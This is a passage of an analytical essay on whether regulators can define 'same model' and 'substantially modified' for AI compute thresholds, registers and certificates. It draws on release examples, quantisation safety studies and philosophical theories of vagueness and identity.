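# "Same model", "same system" and "substantially modified": vagueness in AI compute thresholds, registration and certification

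## What rules about AI models need to identify

Laws on artificial intelligence attach duties to a particular "model" or "system" and to the people who make, sell or change it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the developer of a very large model to notify the European Commission. It also requires the maker of a system for certain sensitive uses to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. To enforce duties like these, officials must be able to tell one model from another and recognise a model after its developer has changed it. But developers change their models constantly, and other firms copy, shrink and rebuild them. The question is whether lawmakers can define terms such as "same model", "same system" and "substantially modified" precisely enough to settle every case.

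A model here means a trained network, consisting of an architecture (the fixed plan of calculations) and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An AI system is one or more models plus the software, prompts, tools and settings through which people use them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on a review of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It counts something as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet this test, but a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text) does not, and neither does a database from which the system fetches documents. An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise frozen model, also meets the test, so a firm that swaps the adapter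 has changed the model. An official can use this test to separate a model from the rest of its system, but not to decide when a changed model has become a different one.

### How developers make and modify models

Development starts with pre-training, in which the developer takes a network whose weights encode nothing useful and adjusts them on a huge body of text so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Later stages adjust the same weights for narrower purposes. The network learns from examples of good answers in supervised fine-tuning, from pairs of better and worse answers in preference tuning, and from rewards for its outputs in reinforcement learning.

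*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents an unusually complete training run. The developers pre-trained a network on 7.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), continued on roughly 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning material, lengthened the text it can handle from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, and then completed the three later stages. They published six checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at one moment), each under its own name. The developers' plan determined where one checkpoint ended and the next began. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and the team could have saved and named the result after any of them.

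An invented family of releases gives the later arguments something fixed to work on.

| Release | What its maker does | Its weights |
|---|---|---|
| M | A developer pre-trains a new network with 9×10²⁴ FLOP | New |
| M-chat | The same developer trains M further | M's, adjusted |
| M-4bit | Someone quantises M-chat | M-chat's, rounded |
| M-code | Another firm fine-tunes M | M's, adjusted |
| M-mini | Someone distils M-chat into a smaller network | New |
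| M-merge | Someone combines M with an unrelated model | Depends on the method |
| M-agent | Someone gives M-chat tools | Identical to M-chat's |

A close real counterpart to M-code is Composer 2, a coding model that the code-editor company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on a mix of data dominated by code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For the successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. These are the company's figures, but if they are roughly right, the "modification" took three to six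 times as much compute as the original, so describing a model as "fine-tuned" sets no upper limit on how much it has changed.

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely to save memory. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of the original size. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the models people run on phones and laptops are usually copies of this kind, often made by a third party with a single command.

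Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. M-mini is a typical example: a small new network that reproduces much of M-chat's behaviour but has none of its weights. But distillation does not always produce a second model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor inserted hints into the text its model was working from, used the model with the hints as the teacher, and trained the same model to match it without the hints. An official who knows only that a developer "used distillation" therefore cannot tell whether there is a new model.

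Merging combines the weights of several models into one set, most simply by averaging them. Liu and colleagues did this in mid-training with variants of their own network. M-merge is harder to make. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* that nearly all successful merging joins models descended from the same pre-trained network. Models from unrelated families have layers that differ in number and size, and a weight in one has no counterpart in the other, so an average of the two is meaningless. Most existing methods therefore train one model on the outputs of the others, which is close to distillation. Chen and colleagues' method keeps the target network and learns corrections to its adapter from the adapters of the other models. If M-merge were made that way, it would get skills from both parents but most of its weights from only one.

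Building M-agent involves no training. Its maker connects M-chat to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, and writes a prompt explaining them. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, M-agent is a new system containing an existing model.

### Three rules that depend on sameness

A compute threshold imposes duties on models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, so whoever applies it has to decide which training to add up. According to the European Commission, the EU threshold for the largest models is 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute. M falls just short of this. If M and M-chat are one model at two stages of its training, any further training beyond 10²⁴ FLOP puts it over the threshold. If M-chat is a new model, its count starts from zero, and a developer could stay under any threshold by saving the weights at intervals and giving them a new name each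 time. Adding M's compute to M-code's would make a firm responsible for computation that somebody else paid for. It is also unclear whether M-chat's training counts towards M-mini, which took on M-chat's abilities but none of its weights.

Whoever keeps a register has to decide how many entries the family needs. One per product name gives seven. One per distinct set of weights gives six, because M-agent and M-chat share theirs. One per pre-training run gives two or three, depending on how M-merge is counted. None of these counts is obviously the natural one, and real releases complicate each of them. Cursor uses feedback from live users to ship an improved Composer checkpoint several times a day, so a register organised by weights would gain several entries daily for what customers see as one product. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the opposite case, with two product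 names for "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and different safeguards around them. With the earlier Claude Fable 5, some queries went to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safeguard triggered, which Anthropic expected in fewer than 5% of sessions. Someone looking up "Fable 5" in a register would have needed to find both models.

The holder of a certificate (any official or third-party statement that a model or system passed an evaluation) wants to know whether it still applies after a change. The size of the change is a poor guide. Kaya compared three small chat models with their 4-bit quantised copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals), while its 4-bit copy complied with only 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests in the same style, so it had not simply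 become better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5-3B shifted the other way on a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. An automated judge found that the original went on to harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2%. The third model showed no significant shift, and neither did the first two in a different 4-bit format. The evidence is limited to three models of three to four billion parameters, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) records that earlier studies of ordinary quantisation disagree with one another. But one clear instance is enough to show that a copy most people would call the same model can behave differently from the one tested. Kaya concludes that testers have to compare each build with its original.

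So the answers can differ between rules. Whether M-4bit is a separate model matters a good deal for a certificate on how often M-chat refuses dangerous requests, but hardly at all for a compute threshold, because M-4bit involves almost no new training.

### Sameness over time and sameness at one time

Some of these questions concern one thing before and after a change, and others concern two things that exist side by side. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, which is about sameness over time, a hospital uses a certified system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints meant to reduce unfairness by age, and extends the part that explains its outputs. The hospital's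 own engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays level and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it has become a different one and should be assessed again.

In his other example, a vendor offers two face-recognition systems, A and B, for border control at two airports. Both use the same open-source models and went through the same conformity procedures, but A is faster and costs more. The authorities hold that A and B are the same device for their purposes, since passengers queue anyway, and refuse to pay the difference. The parties disagree about whether two systems offered at the same time are the same. Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act deals with change over time, through its term "substantial modification", but has no test of its own for sameness at one time. *Update Opacity* (2026) adopts his account of how the Act handles updates.

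"Same" can also mean exactly alike. Two new cars of one make and colour can be exactly alike but are still two cars, and a car remains the same car after a respray changes how it looks. If two hospitals download M-4bit, their files match digit for digit. A register of models would presumably list one entry, but an inspector who has to make sure that every installation is repaired must count two. The software described in *Gypscie* (2026), which tracks models across computing platforms, calls one model stored in several places a "copy", and uses "version" for what results when the training process changes but the architecture doesn't. By that scheme, M-chat is plausibly a version of M. An airport official who calls A and B "the same" means only that they are alike in the respects that matter at a border. Philosophers handle these differences with criteria of identity, which are rules stating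 when x and y are the same thing of a given kind.

### What "settling every case" could mean

A rule's definition of "same model" settles every case if it gives the answer "same" or "different" for every pair of releases that present or future techniques could produce. For "substantially modified", the pair is the model or system before and after the change. However, "gives the answer" can mean several things, and a definition may do well on one reading and badly on another.

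On the weakest reading, an answer exists if the definition and the facts together determine it, even if nobody knows what it is. Suppose a law counted M-code as a new model if the second firm's training used more than a third of the compute used to train M, a threshold close to the Commission's own guideline. The ratio is a definite number, so it either exceeds a third or does not. A law that used the phrase "substantially different in capability" instead may not determine an answer. Someone could know every fact about M and M-code and still be unable to say whether they differ substantially, because the pair is a borderline case.

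A stronger reading requires that people can find the answer. The maker of M-code may not know how much compute went into M if M's developer never published the figure. Tests of behaviour can also leave the answer unknown. In the Qwen2.5-3B comparison, the shift towards harmful replies was 6.2 percentage points according to Kaya's automated judge and 19.4 according to Kaya's own labelling of a sample, with a margin from 6.0 to 33.4. If a rule voided certificates after a shift of ten points, there would be an answer to whether that copy's certificate was void, but the study could not establish it.

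The answer must also serve the purpose of the rule. Suppose a rule counts two models as the same if and only if their weights and architecture match exactly. This definition meets the other two requirements, and a computer can check it in moments for any two files, but it fails this one. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, a milder rounding, and found no measurable change in how often they produced harmful content, although at most 35% of their replies matched the original's word for word. The exact-match rule would void a certificate for each of those copies. It would also treat M-chat as unchanged after someone had removed every filter around it. That is correct about the model, but people relying on the system would have lost the protection of those filters.

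Sun and colleagues argue that a legal definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions that a non-specialist can apply, rest on features that authorities can observe or check in documents, and cover what the law is meant to govern. Their own definition of a model comes close but does not fully meet these requirements. Their answer to whether a filter on inputs or outputs belongs to the model is "yes in some cases", depending on whether the filter contains trained parameters, and they confine the definition to present-day neural networks. The Commission claims less for its guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, and the Commission expects that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". A court that has to rule on M-code will reach a verdict even if the wording of the law does not determine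 one.

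## Vagueness and borderline cases

When a court cannot tell from a law's wording how it applies to M-code, usually one of the words is vague. Philosophers identify vague words by three features. First, a vague word has borderline cases. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not settle the question. Second, it has no apparent sharp boundary. Nobody can name the height at which a man becomes tall. Third, anyone can use it to build a sorites, an argument that moves from a clear case to an absurd one by steps that each seem too small to matter. Vague words are the norm, and Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, directs anyone who wants precise terms to the languages of logic and mathematics.

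The third mark, susceptibility to sorites arguments, is a symptom of vagueness and probably not its definition. Most theorists think that these arguments contain a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the arguments may stop looking convincing once somebody finds it, but "tall" would be as vague as before.

### What vagueness is not

A case can be doubtful merely because someone lacks information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, consult other charts. The boy is an "absolute" borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter. An unpublished figure for M's training compute creates only the first kind of doubt, which disclosing the figure would remove.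 Whether M and M-code differ "substantially" can stay open even when every figure is known, and more testing would not help then because the meaning of the word does not settle the question.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, invented three definitions of a "nice" number to keep vagueness apart from its neighbours:

- A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Nothing decides the case of 14, so the word is vague.
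- A number is nice if and only if it is greater than 15, and, by a separate definition, if and only if it is greater than 14. The word is ambiguous, and 15 is nice in one sense only.
- A number is nice if and only if it is greater than 15. The word is very general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it is perfectly precise.

Even with the last definition, mathematicians may be unable to decide whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), but this would be due to ignorance about numbers rather than vagueness.

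"AI model" is general because it covers image generators as well as chatbots, which is harmless in itself. "Same" is ambiguous between "exactly alike" and "one and the same thing", but a drafter can fix that by stating the intended meaning. Vagueness is harder to remove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners would think the speaker was giving the word a special sense for a special purpose.

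Friedrich Waismann described a further kind of gap, open texture, in "Verifiability" (1945). Chemists apply the word "gold" without hesitation, but if a substance passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new sort of radiation, no existing rule for the word would settle whether it was gold. Nobody can write a definition that covers every such case in advance. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but its drafters never thought about a child's electric toy car. They had not decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's pleasure, so whoever applies the rule has to decide it now.

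A law that identified a model by its pre-training run would be in the same position. It would apply clearly to M-chat and M-4bit, and the first unclear case would arise when somebody made M-merge, which may come from two pre-training runs. Fine separates words that have borderline cases from words that could have them, which is roughly Waismann's distinction. If everyone had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would still be vague in the second sense. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* disputes whether open texture is the possibility of vagueness. The distinction matters to drafters because they can search existing techniques for borderline cases, but not techniques that nobody has invented yet.

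### A sorites for "same model"

Suppose a developer goes on training M and saves a checkpoint after every training step, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. M₀ is M before any further training, M₁ is the result of one step, and so on up to M₁₀₀₀₀₀. All the new data consists of protein sequences. By the end the network continues protein sequences and can no longer write a sentence of English. The argument runs:

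1. M₀ is the same model as M.
2. If M₀ is the same model as M, then M₁ is the same model as M.
3. If M₁ is the same model as M, then M₂ is the same model as M.
4. And so on, up to: if M₉₉₉₉₉ is the same model as M, then M₁₀₀₀₀₀ is the same model as M.
5. Therefore M₁₀₀₀₀₀ is the same model as M.

Premise 1 is trivial. The conditionals all rest on one general claim, that a single training step never yields a new model. This claim is hard to deny when the step makes no difference that anyone could notice in use. The conclusion follows by applying one basic rule a hundred thousand times: from "P" and "if P then Q", infer "Q".

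The argument also works backwards. M₁₀₀₀₀₀ is not the same model as M. So M₉₉₉₉₉ is not the same model as M either, because removing one training step cannot turn a different model into M. Repeating this inference leads to the conclusion that M₀ is not the same model as M. The same style of reasoning therefore proves both that no amount of training makes a new model and that M is not the same model as itself.

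Someone who counts models by pre-training run will accept the conclusion in step 5 as true, because every checkpoint in the series comes from M's run. A sorites needs a series in which the term clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. We can easily build one for this view too, by replacing M's weights one at a time with those of an unrelated network that has the same architecture. After the last replacement, the file is identical to the unrelated network. The versions in between might be useless as software, but there is no obvious number of replaced weights at which the result stops descending from M.

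The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox gives an everyday example, quoting Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who does not care about the difference that one chocolate will make. A provider that ships small updates several times a day, as Cursor does with Composer, could likewise say that each was too slight to count as a substantial change, and after a year it might be selling something quite different.

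The natural response is to deny one of the conditionals, but this seems to require a sharp boundary, which vague words appear to lack. If M₀ is the same model as M and M₁₀₀₀₀₀ is not, then by ordinary arithmetic there is a lowest-numbered checkpoint that is not the same model. The checkpoint just before it is still the same model, so a single step made the difference.

### Where the theories block the argument

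One quick response is to say that M₁ is already a different model. This exact-match rule blocks the argument at the first conditional, but it also means that even the slightest rounding of the weights makes a new model. The main theories of vagueness try to keep the looser ordinary use of terms like "same model".

**Epistemicism** accepts the sharp boundary. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that one of the conditionals is false and that nobody can know which. Suppose M₄₀₀₀₀ is the last checkpoint that is the same model as M. An expert who believes that M₄₀₀₀₀ is the same model is right, but would have believed the same of M₄₀₀₀₁, which is practically indistinguishable, and been wrong. The expert is therefore right by luck, which is not knowledge, so people can know only about cases that are not too close to the boundary. Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how all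 speakers use the word, but in a way that is very hard to trace.

Many philosophers find it incredible that rough habits of speech could fix such an exact line. The rule leading from usage to boundaries would also have to be unknowable, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sorites entry argues, one could recognise the right rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. The problem is worse for "same model", which has a short history in AI and little settled usage. Williamson replies that no theory of vagueness can calculate what a word applies to from facts about its use, so it is unfair to demand this of his alone. He also proposes that where usage is evenly balanced, the statement is false, because falsehood is just the absence of truth. This looks awkward for paired terms such as "same model" and "new model", because if speakers were evenly divided over M₄₀₀₀₀,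 both would be false of it. To avoid that, one term would have to mean simply the denial of the other, and usage does not show which.

If Williamson is right, "same model" has a true boundary, but a legislator's cut-off could match it only by accident, and no later evidence could confirm the match. There would already be an answer to whether any two releases are the same model. That would satisfy the weakest reading of "settling every case", but officials would be no better off.

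**Supervaluationism**, which Fine developed in 1975, treats the meaning of a vague word as incomplete. "Same model" can be made completely precise in many ways that respect all the clear cases, and each is an admissible sharpening. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

Suppose there were only three sharpenings, which count a further-trained model as new if the extra training used more than a tenth, a third or a half of M's compute. A version with 1% extra training is the same model on all three, so "It is the same model" is true. A version with 25% extra is new on the first sharpening but the same on the other two, so "It is the same model" is neither true nor false. The claim that no single step ever yields a new model is false, because every sharpening draws a line somewhere. But no particular step crosses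 the line on all three, because each sharpening draws it in a different place. Fine suspects that people accept the claim partly because the line shifts in this way.

Critics reply that the theory still implies a sharp boundary, because it counts "Some step turns M into a new model" as true even though no particular step can truly be said to do so. Supervaluationists answer that the boundary would be sharp only if a particular step could truly be said to turn M into a new model. Fine draws a comparison with ambiguous sentences. "Either John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank is meant, but if he went to the river bank and not the money bank, neither half of the sentence is true in both senses. Keefe (2000) defends a version of the theory that stays very close to standard logic. According to the sorites entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she accepts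 its remaining oddities because she thinks it does better overall than its rivals. Fine has since moved away from the theory. In work published in 2020, he holds that judgement must give out somewhere along such a series, but that there is no particular point at which it must. Williamson objects that the logic this requires rules out too many harmless inferences.

On Fine's 1975 theory, a legislator who puts the line at a third of the original compute chooses one admissible sharpening, which extends the meaning of the word without changing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness instead treats any stipulated line as a departure from literal usage, to be judged by how simple and fruitful it is and how much ordinary usage it preserves. Both views lead to similar advice, because a line through the unclear cases leaves settled usage alone. The exact-match rule overturns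 cases that most speakers find clear, so it gives the word a new meaning and is not an admissible sharpening.

**Degree theories** allow statements to be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let "M₀ is the same model as M" have the value 1, and let the value fall by 0.00001 with each step until it reaches 0 at M₁₀₀₀₀₀. On a standard rule, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if P then Q" loses exactly as much truth as is lost between P and Q:

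value of (if P then Q) = 1 − (value of P − value of Q), where P is truer than Q.

Each conditional then has the value 0.99999. People accept them all because each is almost true, but a hundred thousand losses of 0.00001 add up to 1, so the conclusion is completely false.

Fine's objection, which he illustrated with a blob of colour between pink and red, concerns logically related statements. At M₅₀₀₀₀, "it is the same model" and "it is a new model" both have the value 0.5. The usual rule gives an "and" statement the value of its less true part, so "it is both the same model and a new one" is half true, when it ought to be plainly false. Edgington avoids this by rejecting the rule that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts. Her degrees combine much as probabilities do, so two statements that exclude each other can never be jointly true to any degree. The problem of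 how to assign the numbers remains. Models differ in their weights, skills and refusals, and a version that has changed greatly in one respect may have hardly changed in another, so there may be no single scale of sameness for them all.

A model is either registered or not, so an official who treats "this is the same model" as true to some degree must still decide what degree is enough. Setting a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.9, makes the term all-or-nothing. Regulators could instead grade the duty itself, for example by requiring more retesting the further a version is from the original.

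According to **contextualism**, what "same model" applies to shifts with the situation during the argument. Someone comparing two neighbouring checkpoints has good reason to treat them alike, so the boundary never falls between the two being compared. Each conditional is therefore true while someone is considering it, but the conditionals are never all true in a single context. Diana Raffman predicted that people who switch from "blue" to "green" along a series of shades, and then turn back, will keep calling some shades "green" that they had just called "blue". An experiment she ran with two psychologists confirmed this. If officials behave the same way, two who review the same checkpoints from opposite ends could disagree about the middle ones solely because of the order.

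Jason Stanley answers with a sorites that seems to leave no room for a shift in meaning: if this checkpoint is the same model as M, then that one is too, and if that one is, then the next one is too. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both have to be tired at the same time, so "too" appears to keep the meaning fixed. Raffman replies that "too" need not fix the meaning of vague words. In "an elephant is big and so is a flea", "big" sets a different standard for each animal. Her reply does not address the worry that an argument can exist without anyone going through it, and that a theory about what speakers do while they compare cases may explain only why the premises look true.

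Delia Graff Fara holds that a vague word has an unknowable boundary, which shifts between contexts with people's interests. On her view, two things count as the same for present purposes when telling them apart isn't worth the trouble. This fits the way M-4bit can matter for a certificate but hardly at all for a compute threshold. A statute can specify the purpose by defining "same model" separately for each rule, but borderline cases will remain, just as "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" is still vague. A numerical cut-off goes further by fixing a boundary that keeps moving in ordinary speech, so for a contextualist it introduces a new word.

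The theories disagree about what a legislator does when drawing a line, but none of them gives a way to derive the right number from the meaning of "same model". Sainsbury's *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990) explains why drawing a line can still be legitimate. An art shop may put its paints on a shelf marked "red" and a shelf marked "yellow", although the yellowest of the reds is barely distinguishable from the reddest of the yellows. The meaning of "red" neither requires nor forbids a division at that point. The shopkeeper's reasons for it have to be practical, and Sainsbury thinks the same of legal lines drawn where the concept has no boundary.

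### Why a third category does not remove the vagueness

Adding a category for unclear changes does not remove the vagueness, because "unclear" has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Suppose a definition sorts changes into "same", "new" and "unclear", and sends the unclear ones to a regulator. M₀ is clearly the same model as M. If it is hard to believe that one training step turns M into a new model, it is just as hard to believe that one step turns a clear case into an unclear one. So if M₀ is clearly the same model as M, M₁ is too, and repeating this reasoning for each step leads to the conclusion that M₁₀₀₀₀₀ is clearly the same model as M. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and James, with slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

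Under the three-way rule, this would become a dispute about who decides. A provider could insist that its release is clearly the same model and needs no referral, while an official could call it unclear. Both positions would be defensible even with complete information about the release.

Dividing cases into finer classes does not remove the sharp boundary. Sainsbury points out that one boundary makes two classes and two make three, and that if those two boundaries are themselves unclear, allowing for that takes four boundaries and five classes. However far the division goes, the cases free of all doubt still form a class that has to end at one particular step. "You do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", he writes. Theories of vagueness have the same problem. Degree theorists are left with a sharp line between statements with the value 1 and statements with slightly lower values. For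 supervaluationists, "admissible sharpening" is itself a vague term, so a legislator who picks a line near the edge of the unclear region cannot be sure that it is admissible.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion. Raffman points out that speakers do not ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "million", because the result is confusing, though still meaningful. Fine, who believes in the higher orders, concedes that we seem to have no intuitions about orders beyond the second or third. The dispute between provider and official requires only second-order vagueness.

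Numerical cut-offs would end that dispute. The definition could classify a model as the "same" after extra training of up to 10% of the original compute, "new" above 50% and "unclear" in between. Sainsbury defines a similar word, "child*", by heartbeats. Anyone whose heart has beaten fewer than 1,000,000 times is a child*, anyone over 1,000,050 is not, and anyone in between is borderline. He denies that the word is vague, because both its edges are sharp. But "unclear" would then cover every model between 10% and 50%, whether or not anyone was in doubt about it, and the drafter would have to justify two cut-offs instead of one. Higher-order vagueness does not prevent drafters from setting these cut-offs. Fine observes that "small", when applied to numbers, may be vague at every level and can still be made perfectly precise.

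## Identity and kinds of thing

A numerical cut-off makes a definition precise, but the drafter still has to decide what kind of thing it covers. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that counting requires a kind. What lies on the table may be one deck or fifty-two cards, so "how many?" has no answer until we specify what to count. Whether things are "the same" also depends on the kind we have in mind. If two colleagues ride the number 56, one at 10:25 and the other at 12:30, they take the same bus if "bus" means a route, but different buses if it means a particular journey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* treats the bus case as simple ambiguity. The two answers do not conflict because they concern different things.

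John Locke coined the word "sortal" in 1690 for nouns that sort things into kinds. Philosophers have used it in several ways since, but most agree that "horse" and "book" are sortals and "red" is not. A sortal provides a way to count things of a kind and to determine when one is the same as another. "Red thing" arguably fails to do this, because half of a red ball is also a red thing. Locke also thought that the conditions for staying the same depend on the kind. A lump of matter that loses one atom is a different lump, but an oak that grows from a seedling into a tree is the same oak, although nearly all its matter is new.

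Locke distinguished real essences, which are fixed by nature and mostly unknown to us, from nominal essences, which people put together somewhat arbitrarily. "AI model" presumably has only a nominal essence. If so, legislators have no hidden fact about models to discover, and a lot depends on which idea people attach to the word.

### Whether identity is relative to a kind

The philosopher P. T. Geach held that "same" needs a noun, and drew the radical conclusion that x and y can be the same F but different Gs. If a sculptor melts down one bronze statue and casts another from the metal, the two are the same bronze but different statues. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so they likewise look like the same model but different products.

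Wiggins (1967), in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, agrees that we should always be ready to ask "the same what?", but denies that two correct answers can conflict. His proof relies on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if a and b are one thing, whatever is true of a is true of b. Applied to the two Claude releases, it runs:

1. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1.
2. Fable 5.1 is the same product as Fable 5.1, since everything is the same as itself.
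3. By Leibniz's Law and step 1, whatever is true of Fable 5.1 is true of Mythos 5.1.
4. Therefore Mythos 5.1 is the same product as Fable 5.1.

The conclusion is false, so the argument contains a mistake. Wiggins would say that the names refer to the weights in "the same model" but to things that contain the weights and much else in "different products".

He explains away apparent cases of relative identity in several ways, and three of them fit AI well. The first is constitution. A jug is made of bits of china but cannot be identical with the collection of bits, because smashing the jug destroys it but not the bits. Likewise, M-agent contains M-chat's weights but is not identical with them.

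Another explanation is that some nouns have what Wiggins calls "titular" uses. A petitioner who returns to an office may see "the same official" even though a different person now holds the post. The Cornish Riviera Express can be the same train as in 1911 even if none of its coaches are the same. "Composer" seems to work like this, since the name applies to whichever checkpoint Cursor is currently running.

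The third involves words for phases. A boy who grows up to be Lord Mayor does not become a different human being, because "boy" describes only one stage of a human life. If "base model" and "chat model" are also words for phases, M-chat could be M at a later stage.

Geach's view still has defenders, including Molto (2019), in *Relativizing identity*. Its main drawback is that it has to restrict Leibniz's Law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002), which is sympathetic to the view, acknowledges that philosophers have done little systematic work on how. Legal reasoning routinely depends on this law. An official applies it when arguing "the developer notified us of this model, that release is the same model, so the developer has notified us of that release". If "same model" allowed the two releases to differ in some respects, the official would need a further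 rule about which facts about one also hold for the other. A drafter is therefore safer with Wiggins's approach, which gives the model and the product separate names and separate duties.

### What kind of thing a model is

People use "model" for at least four kinds of thing, and each has its own test of sameness. The table applies these tests to three pairs from the invented family. The last pair is M-chat before and after its developer adjusts the weights slightly and keeps the name.

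| "Model" as | Test of sameness | M and M-chat | M-chat and M-mini | M-chat before and after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Architecture and every number match | Different | Different | Different |
| Line of descent | Both go back to one pre-training run | Same | Different | Same |
| Pattern of behaviour | Both respond alike | Different | Perhaps the same | Probably the same |
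| Product | The maker offers both as one product | Different | Different | Same |

The test for weights is the cleanest. It resembles the rule for mathematical sets, which are the same if and only if they have the same members. A list of numbers with one number changed is a different list, so if a model is its weights, engineers can only replace it, not update it. Their statement "We have updated the model" makes sense only if the model is something that lasts through changes of weights, such as a line of descent or a product.

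These longer-lasting things have much less definite tests of identity. The *Sortals* entry asks whether Rice Institute ceased to exist in 1960 or became Rice University. Its name and parts of its charter changed, but the buildings, staff and students stayed the same. We have no agreed criterion for institutions to settle this, and a line of descent or a product could also change piece by piece.

"Pattern of behaviour" may not belong on the list. Geach invented the word "surman" and stipulated that two men are the same surman if they share a surname. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the resulting statements identity statements in name only, because such men are merely alike in a certain respect. Two networks that respond alike would be "the same model" in this weak sense.

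The word "model" therefore seems to cover several sortals, and a statute that uses it without choosing among them is ambiguous as well as vague. Even if the statute chooses one, a regulator may still be unable to count the models on a register. Wiggins observed in later work that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so "how many crowns is he wearing?" has no definite answer, although we can tell whether this is the crown he wore last year. A frozen network with an adapter attached raises the same difficulty, because the combination is a model and so is the network inside it.

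### Why small updates do not add up

Identity is transitive, but "not substantially different from" is not. If a is b and b is c, then a is c. Suppose a statute counts two versions as the same model if their scores on a fixed set of 100 programming problems differ by less than five. M solves 50 of the problems, its first update solves 53 and its second solves 56. The statute counts M and the first update as the same model, and it also counts the first and second updates as the same model. By transitivity, M and the second update must be the same model too, but the statute counts them as different because their scores differ by six.

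This problem is separate from the sorites, because the statute has an exact boundary. Anyone can check which side of it a pair falls on, but the statute still contradicts itself if "same" means identity. Wiggins mentions a biological parallel, the ring species. Neighbouring populations around the ring interbreed, but the two at its ends do not, so "can interbreed with" does not sort the animals into separate species.

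One repair is to count two versions as the same if a chain of small changes connects them. This relation is transitive, but it sets no limit on the total change. A developer could go from 50 problems to 98 in steps of three or four and still have the original model. The chain rule also gives odd results when things exchange parts. Suppose a cobbler has a new sandal and a worn one, each made of a strap and a sole, and swaps the straps and then the soles. If replacing one part never makes a new sandal, the worn sandal now consists entirely of new parts and the new one of worn parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, calls it "surely the wrong result", because the cobbler has in effect taken each sandal apart and reassembled it in the other's place. Similarly, if somebody exchanged weights one at a time between M and an unrelated network of the same architecture,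 they would end up with the two original lists of numbers, but under the chain rule the networks would have changed places.

The same entry suggests a better repair, comparing every version with a fixed baseline. Two versions are the same relative to a baseline if each differs from it by less than the permitted amount. With M as the baseline, the first update counts as the same as M and the second does not. This removes the contradiction, but the answer depends on the baseline. If the first update is the baseline, all three versions count as the same, because each is within five problems of it. A statute would therefore have to name the baseline, for instance the version that an assessor last examined in full. If officials instead made the newest release the baseline after each small update, the changes could add up without limit, as they do under the chain rule.

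### Branching and merging

Fixing a baseline does not help when a model has several descendants. Suppose M-chat and M-code both descend from M. If M-chat is M and M-code is M, then M-chat is M-code. But they have different weights and owners, and one firm could delete its model while the other kept selling its own. So they cannot both be M, at least if "is" expresses identity.

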